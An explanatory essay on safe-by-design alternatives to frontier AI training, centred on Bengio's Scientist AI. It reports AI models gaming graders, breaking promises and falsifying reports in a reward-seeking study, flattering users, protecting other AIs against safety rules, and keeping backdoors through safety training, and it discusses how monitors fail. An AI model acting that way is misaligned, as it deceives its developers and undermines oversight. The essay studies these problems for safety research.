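# Safe-by-design alternatives to current frontier AI training, and whether they can compete commercially

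## How frontier models are trained, and what safe by design means

Safe-by-design AI is a group of research proposals for building advanced AI systems whose safety comes from the training objective, the structure of the system or a mathematical proof. The proposals respond to how companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Those companies train a model to imitate human writing, then to earn rewards, and afterwards correct behaviour they dislike. Critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that this method gives models goals nobody chose. Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would train a model to estimate what is true without giving it outcomes to pursue. Other proposals rely on proofs, different objectives for AI agents, or the choice of training data. A safer design protects few people if developers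 cannot afford to use it, so it also matters whether these proposals can compete commercially.

### The current recipe

If someone uploads an archive, says they have forgotten the password, and asks a model to open it, the reply depends on how far the model is through its training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Bengio says in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the training material is a large fraction of everything ever digitized. A model fresh from this stage has learned a good deal about archive formats and password-guessing software, but it only continues text. Given the request about the archive, it might write a post from another forum user with the same problem.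 Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe such models as erratic and poor at following instructions, even though most of the capabilities are already present.

Next the developer trains the model to give answers people like. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly scored outputs more likely. Some developers replace part of the human judging with an AI that follows written rules. The model now answers the archive request with a courteous explanation of which recovery tools exist and how to run them. Dung and Mai point out that the method assumes raters can recognise good work and that the reward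 model represents their preferences faithfully. If raters prefer reassuring answers, the model may promise an easy recovery even when the password is long and the prospects are poor, a form of flattery called sycophancy.

In reinforcement learning on tasks, an automatic grader can replace the human rater. Bengio distinguishes two forms. In one, the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns to write out a private chain of thought before replying. In the other, agentic training, it learns to use software tools and act. The model can then write a script to open the archive, run it and, if it fails, try a longer list of passwords until the file opens. But the grader rewards only what it can check. If it checks only that a folder of extracted files exists, a model can earn the same score by filling a folder with invented files, which researchers call reward hacking.

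Developers add refusals and monitors last, although in practice they mix the stages. Suppose the archive holds a colleague's payroll records. Developers reward the model for declining requests like that, and it learns to decline them but still knows how to crack passwords. They also add monitors, which are separate programs that read requests, answers or actions and flag or block some of them. The measures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include automated review of logs after the event, sealed-off computing environments and classifiers that block actions.

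Refusal training and monitors are post-hoc fixes, added after the model has acquired its abilities. They can fail for mundane reasons. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its report's section on chemical and biological weapons that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. They can also fail for deeper reasons. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Human feedback, fine-tuning on harmless answers and training against hostile prompts could all fail to remove the backdoor, even when combined.

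### The charge against imitation and reward

Bengio's complaint starts with the text. People wrote it while pursuing goals of their own, and a model that reproduces the patterns in their writing reproduces some of the goals too. These are implicit goals, aims that a model acquires in training and that its designers did not specify. (Verbs such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. Bengio is explicit that his argument needs no claim about consciousness.)

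Bengio's main example is self-preservation, which shows how hard it is to tell whether reward or imitation causes a behaviour. Reward could favour self-preservation because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal, but models could also learn it by imitating human writing, which is full of it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems, at some risk to themselves and with no benefit to the user. Reward explains this behaviour less well. Loyalty copied from human text would explain it, though Bengio offers such explanations as hypotheses.

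There is firmer evidence that models learn bad characters in pretraining and retain them. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which language models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave on many unrelated subjects. A follow-up study traced the effect to internal representations of "evil" personas that the models had learned in pretraining. A small amount of later training can therefore make a model act like one of these personas, though this doesn't show that an ordinary model has adopted their goals.

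Bengio argues that training a model to please raters gives it a vague goal, which it can meet by deceiving or flattering them as well as by doing good work. Beyond hacking the occasional test, a model might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because the model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

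*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking that changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour follows. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took two copies of the same model and trained each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never show an AI model acting on them, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour.

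The measurement is then a subtraction:

R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

R is the share of answers written with double quotation marks. If the two parties influence the model equally, the difference is about zero. A positive difference means the grader has more influence. For most comparisons, the team converted the rates to log-odds because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. They first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but not for the model trained to please the user.

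They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model relative to users, leadership and an invented EU law grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When two parties other than the grader were in conflict, their relative influence changed comparatively little. The run had therefore made the model more attentive to the grader in particular, rather than more deferential in general.

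The team chose quotation marks because they are harmless, but its test of honesty matters more. In that test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish its coding task without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before seeing any of the documents, so they hadn't taught it to do so. It largely stopped once it believed the grader would mark it down. The gap between the two conditions also grew from the early to the late checkpoint on a second test, which tempts the model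 to falsify regulatory reports.

The study covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe any product that people used. The study is still good evidence that rewarding task completion alone made this model focus more on its grader. It also gives a reason to doubt that more of the same training would fix the problem, because a model that predicts its grader well gets the same reward as one that shares its developer's intentions.

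In 2026, AI agents in several security tests gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the cases involving its own models on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Defenders of the current training recipe can reply that the models in use have caused no catastrophe and probably won't soon. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities are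 limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling misalignment out with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and likewise agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because the models were not capable enough. Relying on that reason again is uncomfortable, since developers build each new model to be more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold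 for automating research and development.

### What counts as safe by design

People use "safe by design" in more than one way. Dung and Mai apply it to approaches that aim at principled safety guarantees, most of which avoid neural networks or depart far from the standard training recipe. Lu and Bengio apply it to a whole architecture, in which a supervisory model works alongside permissions, monitors and independent checks. Under this wider usage, a monitor can be part of a safe design, which makes it hard to reject anyone's claim that their system is safe by design.

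The narrower sense is more useful for comparing proposals. A system is safe by design if the reason to expect it to be safe lies in its objective, training process or structure, and does not depend on later correction. Applying this definition means asking what reason there would be to expect the system to be safe without those corrections.

A chatbot trained to refuse is not safe by design, because the argument for its safety depends entirely on the refusal training. Without that training, the chatbot would open a colleague's payroll archive. Refusal training is part of the training process, but it teaches the model not to use an ability it already has. The developer's evidence that the model will refuse comes only from the requests somebody thought to try.

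Removing dangerous data before pretraining can make a model safe by design against a specific hazard. If the developer removes every text on cultivating dangerous pathogens, and the model cannot work out the method from what remains, it lacks that knowledge whether or not its answers are filtered. The same model could still flatter its users and cheat on its coding tests, and a user could paste the missing text into a request. The term "safe by design" therefore makes sense only with a statement of which harm the design prevents and under what conditions.

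The hardest case is a predictor that takes no actions. It has no tools and only returns the probability that a given statement is true, but it can still affect events because people act on its answers. If the developer rewarded it for what happened after it answered, training would favour answers that bring about events that earn reward. The argument that the predictor is safe must therefore rest partly on the training rule. Lu and Bengio rely on such a rule for Scientist AI, in which the predictor is not rewarded for the downstream effects of its predictions, a property they call consequence invariance. Dung and Mai warn that agency might still emerge in a sufficiently capable system, and that people could misuse a system that has none.

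Designs that pass this test can still differ greatly in how much assurance they give. The strongest form is a guarantee, a proof that a defined harm cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. For instance, an engineer might prove that the archive script can never write outside one folder, provided the operating system works as described. Dung and Mai caution that the formal definition of safety may be too narrow, so a system could be proven safe and still cause a catastrophe the definition left out.

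A probabilistic bound is weaker. It limits the chance of harm, again under stated assumptions, and how strict it is depends on what the limit applies to. A limit of one in a million per action allows up to a 10% chance of at least one harmful event over 100,000 actions. Over a million actions, the limits add up to 100%, which rules out nothing. Combining safeguards can lower the chance of harm, but only if they fail independently. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

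A plausible argument gives reasons for a claim, but no one can derive a number from them. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for its current models, in a chain of claims that one sort of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from other sorts is "likely to be mitigated". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that it is difficult to do better because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Safe-by-design researchers hope to provide stronger evidence, but their proofs rest on assumptions, and the case for believing an assumption about a real neural network is often itself a plausible argument.

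### What it would take to compete

Whether a design can compete commercially depends on its capability, training cost, running cost and time to market. Capability is what the system can do that customers will pay for. Training cost covers the computing, data and staff needed to produce it, and running cost covers the computing needed for each answer or action. Time to market is how long customers must wait for it while rivals are already selling. A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A component that checks every step of the archive job for possible harm might double the running cost without changing capability. Training a model from scratch with a new objective mainly adds to training cost and time to market.

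The alignment tax, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax, is whatever capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. They illustrate an extremely high tax with a proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level, which would be perfectly safe from catastrophe but which hardly anyone would accept. Learning from human feedback imposes almost no net tax on the companies that use it, because it makes a model more helpful and less insulting, which they want anyway. Developers sometimes accept taxes between these extremes, such as a loss of time. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

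Dung and Mai also compared seven safety techniques against seven ways they can fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model pretending to be aligned. The techniques that fit current training methods and have a low alignment tax (little added expense or lost capability), such as human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification had the fewest weaknesses. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and train a stronger system on the results. Both techniques had a high alignment tax, and Dung and Mai expected systems trained the Scientist AI way to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. They call the analysis highly exploratory and ran no experiment to measure the tax.

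## Scientist AI: explaining human text instead of imitating it

Bengio wants to train a system by rewarding it for explaining why people wrote what they did, rather than for reproducing their text, as language model pretraining does. Each explanation would include a probability that the writers' claims are true.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) described Scientist AI, without equations, as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described a "truthification pipeline" that rewrites the training data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) renamed this step contextualization in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview. They work with Bengio at LawZero, the Montreal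 non-profit he founded in 2025 to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) supplied the definitions and proofs. In this version, a Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data.

### From raw text to a record

The Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². (If the ground rises to meet a dropped apple, nobody needs gravity.)

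Contextualization rewrites text before the Predictor trains on it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a line from the Flat Earth Society FAQ becomes a record that the FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. That record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward. They call this kind of record a communication act. It records that somebody said something, along with the source, venue and date. The other kind, a factual observation, records a measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. The two kinds have visibly different forms, and the form for facts is called factual syntax. Every record must be one or the other, and most ordinary text becomes a communication act by default, including "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".

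The rewriting adds information and removes none. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor that had mastered such records could in principle still predict the next word of a text by combining the probabilities of all the statements that continue with that word.

The two kinds of record are harder to separate than the definition suggests. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", but astronomers inferred this from measurements, and it is not itself a measurement, a program output or a theorem. Elsewhere, the paper counts scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. The Earth example matters little, but a real pipeline would have to classify millions of less obvious cases, including irony, fiction and newspaper reports of other people's measurements.

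Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026 for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggested that existing language models could label who said what and pick out facts that nearly everybody accepts. Bengio answered that this was the plan, and that a small percentage of errors among the facts would make little difference. That is believable if the errors are scattered, but if one language model does the labelling, the errors will probably reflect that model's biases.

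No trained Scientist AI seems to exist yet, so claims about its behaviour are predictions. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed neither a trained Scientist AI nor a contextualization pipeline. The page is incomplete, since it also omits the formal paper. But LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026.

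### The Explainer and its one compulsory statement

The system observes the FAQ record. It explains what it observes using latent statements, whose truth it does not observe. Examples include "the Earth is accelerating upward", "the Earth is flat" and "the society's members picked up this belief from one another".

For each query, the Explainer, a generative model, proposes a small set of latent statements, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. The Explainer may propose whatever helps, but if a record reports that somebody claimed x, the set must include "x is true". The Predictor must then assign a probability to x, but does not have to accept or reject it. In the interview, Bengio compares this to a psychologist who wants to know why a person said something and does not simply believe it.

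Without that rule, the system could explain claims by other claims. For example, it could explain that members say the Earth is flat because other members say so, which would predict the society's output rather well without considering the Earth's actual shape. The rule also gives the Predictor practice at judging claims in subjects where nobody has supplied verified facts.

The rule puts "x is true" on the list but doesn't ensure that the statement is useful. Bengio and colleagues assume that, given enough data, facts about the world will typically be central to the best explanations, because one fact can help explain many texts. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that fact helps explain laboratory reports, package leaflets and patients' posts in several languages, while an account built only from who said what needs a separate explanation for each. Facts also constrain one another, since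 a drug can't both work and not work, even if Smith said it does and Jones said it doesn't.

This is persuasive for drugs but weaker for rumours and party slogans, which people often repeat for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. The useful facts there are about people, such as whom they trust and what they want others to think. "X is true" could be in the set and contribute almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues present the assumption as something to test in a working system, for example by reading samples of the Explainer's output.

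### What the Predictor estimates

A query has two parts, a statement y and a context x. The Predictor's answer, Q(y|x), is its probability that y is true given x. The answer it should give is

P_n(y|x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the dataset of n contextualized records and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any records come in. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from that prior and those records. It can still be wrong, if the records are few or misleading. When Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, they mean that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what an answer might bring about.

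A small calculation shows what this target does with repetition. Suppose 1,000 members of one community each say that the Earth is flat, and the prior probability of a flat Earth is one in a million. (All the numbers are invented.)

If the members form their views independently, each might say the Earth is flat with probability 60% if it is flat and 30% if it is round. Each statement then doubles the odds of a flat Earth. Twenty statements multiply the odds by about a million, which raises the probability above one half, and 1,000 statements make the reasoner practically certain that the Earth is flat.

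Now add the latent statement "this community shares a belief that the Earth is flat". Say that a community comes to share the belief with probability 50% if the Earth is flat and 1% if it is round. Where the belief is shared, every member repeats it. Where it isn't, members judge for themselves as before. After n statements the odds of a flat Earth have grown by a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ)

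The numerator is the probability of hearing n such statements if the Earth is flat, and the denominator is the probability if it is round. As n grows, 0.6ⁿ and 0.3ⁿ approach zero, so the ratio approaches 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

| Statements heard | Factor, members judge independently | Probability of a flat Earth | Factor, belief may be shared | Probability of a flat Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 2.6 | 0.0003% |
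| 5 | 32 | 0.003% | 43 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% | 50 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | practically 100% | 50 | 0.005% |

Once a shared belief is a possible explanation, the last 990 statements add nothing to the case for a flat Earth. Instead, the statements are evidence about the community. If the Earth is round, the probability that members share the belief rises from 1% to 81% after five statements and to 99.9% after ten. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with flat-Earth text, where each repetition gives the system more evidence about the people who write it. By contrast, a single measurement that is 1,000 times more likely on a round Earth would cut the probability of a flat Earth from one in 20,000 to one in 20 million.

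This protection works only if the Explainer proposes the shared belief and the reasoner assigns a high enough probability to communities sharing false beliefs. Without the proposal, the system would again double the odds every time. If the reasoner set the probability at one in a million instead of 1%, the factor would be 500,000 and the probability of a flat Earth would be about a third.

Wiblin pointed out that current models don't claim the Earth is flat, even though plenty of people do. Bengio largely agreed about conspiracy theories and turned to biases that most people share, which current models do pick up. He expects Scientist AI to pick these up less easily because its explanations must fit everything else it has seen. That should help where other evidence exists, but when nearly every source repeats the same mistake and no measurements contradict it, the posterior may well contain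 the mistake too.

### Direct answers and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer a query in two ways. One is a single pass through the neural network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. The slower way uses the Explainer. It proposes latent statements, the Predictor samples truth values for them, and the system works out the answer under each sample and takes the average:

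Q(y|x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(y|x, z₁) + … + Q(y|x, z_K)]

Here each z is one sampled explanation with its truth values filled in, and K is the number of samples.

Suppose five members of the community have said that the Earth is flat, and the task is to predict whether a sixth will agree. In about 81 of 100 samples, the community shares the belief and the sixth member is certain to repeat it. In the other 19, the chance is 30%, so the average across all samples is about 87%. A perfectly trained network would give practically the same number directly, but a real one might be inaccurate if its training data included no community like this. The same method could help with mathematics, where the latent statements might form a sketch of a proof that makes a conjecture easier to judge.

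Averaging takes more computation, since each sample needs further calls to the network, but it also gives people a list of the statements behind the answer. This list resembles the chain of thought of a current reasoning model, except that the Predictor must give every statement a probability, and those probabilities are used to calculate the final number.

### Training towards a target nobody can compute

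Training is supposed to penalise the Predictor for its distance from the posterior, but nobody can calculate the posterior for a dataset this size. Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a formula for the training objective J, but they require it to be zero when Q matches P_n on every query and positive otherwise. They describe training as removing inconsistencies, which a trainer can detect without knowing the right answer. Suppose the Predictor gives "the FAQ's author believes the claim" a probability of 40% and, if that is true, gives "the author also teaches it to others" 50%. It must then give 20% to both being true. If it gives 30%, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and training can penalise the mismatch.

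A set of probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still describe a world that doesn't exist, so accuracy also depends on the records and the prior. Consequence invariance keeps the effects of an answer out of the score.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that the trained Predictor will be accurate and, above all, that it will rarely give a confident answer that the posterior doesn't justify, a property they call epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that with enough computation, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask.

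The proof is only a few lines long. A failure of this kind requires a gap of more than five percentage points between Q and P_n, and the paper assumes that gaps of any fixed size become rare as training goes on. The result is therefore little more than a restatement of the assumption. It also gives no rate at which the gaps become rare, so a developer could not use it to tell whether a Predictor trained for three months is cautious enough.

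The argument is more useful for setting margins. If a developer knows that Q is within two percentage points of the posterior, and a decision depends on the posterior being below 5%, the developer can require Q to be below 3%. This works even for questions that nobody can check. A politician's intention can't be observed, but the records and the prior determine whether its posterior probability is below 5%.

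### Does factual syntax carry over to politics?

Wiblin asked whether a Scientist AI could train with no verified facts at all. Bengio said it could not, because the facts teach the Predictor a language, though he doesn't much care what they are about. If every record began with "somebody said", the Predictor would have no training examples of factual syntax used for anything real, so it might answer a question in that syntax with what a person would say.

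He listed three sources of such facts. Mathematicians can supply proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Scientists can supply measurements, but instruments are noisy and some experimenters cheat, so he thinks measurements may need their own syntax. He considers computer programs the most important source, because anyone can run a program and record the output, which does not depend on anybody's opinion.

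None of these covers the subjects people argue about most. For the statement "the minister knew the figures were false", the records might hold her speech, her denial, a rival's accusation and 200 newspaper columns, all of which are communication acts. Bengio hopes the Predictor will have learned from proofs and programs what it means to state a fact, and will apply the same meaning to the statement about the minister.

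There are some reasons to expect this. The Explainer must propose "the minister knew" whenever somebody claims it, so the Predictor is trained on factual statements about politics. The claim and the factual statement use the same words, and the most compact way to represent both is to give those words one shared meaning. A factual statement with a hidden, different meaning should also eventually conflict with paraphrases, translations or consequences of the real one.

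However, "x is true" in factual syntax might come to mean "a well-informed, respectable source would say x". The two meanings nearly always agree in mathematics. Long program runs help to separate them, since no expert can state the output without running the program, but little in the training data would separate them in politics. The Predictor could therefore use the literal meaning for code and the second meaning for claims about ministers, though that would be somewhat less compact than using one meaning throughout. It would then report educated opinion about a minister as fact.

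Bengio describes a milder failure. He told Wiblin that where there is too little evidence, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what a cautious user wants. But if the Predictor has misread the question, for example by taking a statement to mean that educated people believe it, it could still give a probability near 0 or 1, because educated people are often very sure of their opinions. The formal paper rules this out by assuming that, given enough data and computation, the trained Predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement without good grounds. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

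One proposed test compares pairs of queries that differ only in syntax, "x" against "somebody said x". Others check whether answers survive paraphrase and translation and whether they respect contradiction and entailment. Tests are also proposed for subjects where the training data held mostly communication acts. Consistency checks would expose a Predictor with a muddled interpretation of "x", but one that took "x" to mean "respectable sources say x" could pass most of them, because respectable sources are fairly consistent too. A harder test would use questions whose answers came out later. A tester could train the Predictor only on what people claimed about a psychological effect before a large replication, ask for the probability that the effect is real, and compare its answers with the results over a few hundred cases. Until somebody runs a test like that, it is reasonable to hope, but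 on little evidence, that the distinction between "x" and "somebody said x" will carry over to politics and psychology, where people most need a source that doesn't just repeat what others say.

### Contested claims, finite computers and hidden beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether sentences such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system built on true-or-false statements doesn't need to settle this, because it records only that a certain person said "torture is wrong", which everyone can agree on. They add that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a determinate truth value and that nothing guarantees the system will arrive at moral truth.

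This settles how to record a statement, but not how to process it next. The Explainer must add "x is true" to its list when a person asserts a claim, but not when they express a preference, such as "red is the best color". The pipeline therefore needs a rule for labelling "torture is wrong" as one or the other, and choosing that rule means answering the same philosophical question. The developers could leave such statements out of the factual part, but then the system could not answer moral questions in factual syntax.

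Another objection is that nobody can compute the exact probabilities. Just 100 true-or-false statements have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of truth values, about 10³⁰, and Scientist AI is meant to cover everything people can state in words. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and for real systems they rely on the Explainer to pick out the few statements that matter, on safety margins, and on withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. Approximation is normal in machine learning, so the objection doesn't rule out the proposal. But it's unclear how large the safety margins should be, since setting them requires knowing how far Q is from a posterior that nobody can compute, and the paper leaves that measurement to future work. Bengio told Wiblin that he has a recipe for training the system to estimate its own error,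 but that estimate would also come from a neural network and would need to be checked.

The last objection concerns knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in 2021. A model might represent in its weights that the minister lied, because this helps it predict what happens next. When asked, though, it gives the answer a person would give, because its training data taught it to. Its developers can't correct this by training on the right answers, because they don't have them here, and they don't know where in the network to look for what the model knows.

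Scientist AI reduces the problem by expressing the latent knowledge in words. The hidden variables, which have no names in the original ELK problem, are English sentences here, so a user can ask about one directly in factual syntax. The Explainer also can't easily produce a plausible explanation while the real reasoning happens elsewhere, because its statements have to improve the prediction and the Predictor checks each one against the others. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that.

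Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution. A network may hold beliefs that no sentence captures, and the Explainer cannot bring those out. According to the summary of Bengio's 2025 talk, the system may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie. Withholding knowledge can also cause harm, however. If a network had effectively worked out that a bridge design will fail but still put the probability at 50%, it would meet the paper's definition of epistemic caution, and an engineer might build the bridge.

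The promise not to lie is also stronger than what the formal paper supports. The paper says that a goal-seeking process hidden in the Predictor's weights could still give coherent explanations nearly all the time and wrong answers on the questions that matter for safety. It does not claim that honest training data rules this out, but argues that to cause serious harm such a process would need a long series of wrong answers that fit together, and that training is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

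## Scientist AI: the argument that training gives it no goals

Bengio and colleagues rest their case that training is unlikely to give the Predictor hidden goals mainly on consequence invariance.

### What consequence invariance forbids

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never selects a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, to every update of the weights and to the choice between checkpoints. Suppose the Predictor gives a startup a 90% chance of success. The developer may not:

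- reward the Predictor because the startup then succeeded, or because the founder liked the answer
- release several checkpoints and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best
- feed the outcome back into the same training run
- train the Predictor on a calculation of which answers would make its later forecasts more accurate

The last item rules out a possibility Bengio warned of in his 2025 talk, that a system could learn to influence the world by modelling its own future, even if it had no contact with anybody during training.

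The Predictor can still learn about consequences. The developer may train it to estimate how likely the startup is to succeed if the Predictor announces 90%, penalising any departure from the posterior probability. Once the startup has succeeded or failed, the developer may add that record to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it.

Ordinary pretraining already follows the rule, because the text is fixed before training starts. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a pretrained language model has no goals as a predictor of text, though it can imitate people who have them. A developer who follows the rule has to give up the later training on human approval and on the results of actions, which turns a pretrained model into a product.

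Invariance also has a formal definition, based on symmetry. Some swaps of future events change neither the past nor the prior, such as exchanging heads and tails for every future coin toss. A training process is invariant if it treats a Predictor the same as its counterpart under such a swap.

In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance of going up is whatever the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor makes. A Predictor steering the number towards 5 would announce a high chance of going up at both −3 and 3. An invariant Predictor can't do this, because it must treat the two sides as mirror images, so a high chance of going up at 3 requires an equally high chance of going down at −3.

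But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could push the number towards zero from both sides. The formal property therefore excludes some goals and permits others, depending on the symmetries of the prior. They also say the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they have not yet analysed whether one training set-up they suggest would satisfy it.

### An oracle that earns its reward by being right

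Researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. Training one in the obvious way, by waiting for outcomes and rewarding correct predictions, gives it a reason to influence those outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Bengio worries about a system that biases its answers so that engineers give it more computing power, which would improve its later forecasts.

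The usual tool for rewarding forecasters is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score from reporting its real belief. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on these rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. One common rule charges the squared difference between the announced probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If c is the chance of the event once p is public, the average penalty is

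(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The first part measures how wrong the announcement is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't change c, the oracle does best by announcing c. If the forecast can change c, the oracle can also lower its penalty by making the event more predictable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors read the forecast and the startup's chance of success is 20% plus 0.6 times the announced probability. Only a forecast of 50% matches the startup's actual chance, and its average penalty is 0.25. If the oracle announces 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the average penalty falls to 0.20. If it announces 0%, the chance falls to 20% and the average penalty is also 0.20. The scoring rule therefore rewards the oracle equally for a false forecast that pushes the startup towards success and one that pushes it towards failure.

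Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this problem is general. When forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to an honest one. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but again for yes-or-no questions and in a model that includes audits.

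Scientist AI avoids the incentive by training only on records that already exist. Its penalty for a wrong answer about the startup depends on how far the answer is from the posterior it is trained to match, and no announcement can change that posterior.

### Answers that make themselves true

People will still read the Predictor's answers and act on them. Researchers call this performative prediction, and an accurate system has to allow for it. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an action with effects. The system asks how likely the startup would be to succeed if it announced 10%, 20% and so on, and looks for a number q that is still right once announced:

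q = Q(success | the system announces q)

There may be several such numbers, or none. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with three, 10%, 80% and 90%. All three are honest answers, and the founder's prospects depend on which one she and her investors hear.

Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor. The Scaffold must follow written criteria, which could include preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If no number passes the test, it can release the one that comes closest. This is still steering, but people can audit the rule in the code and object to it.

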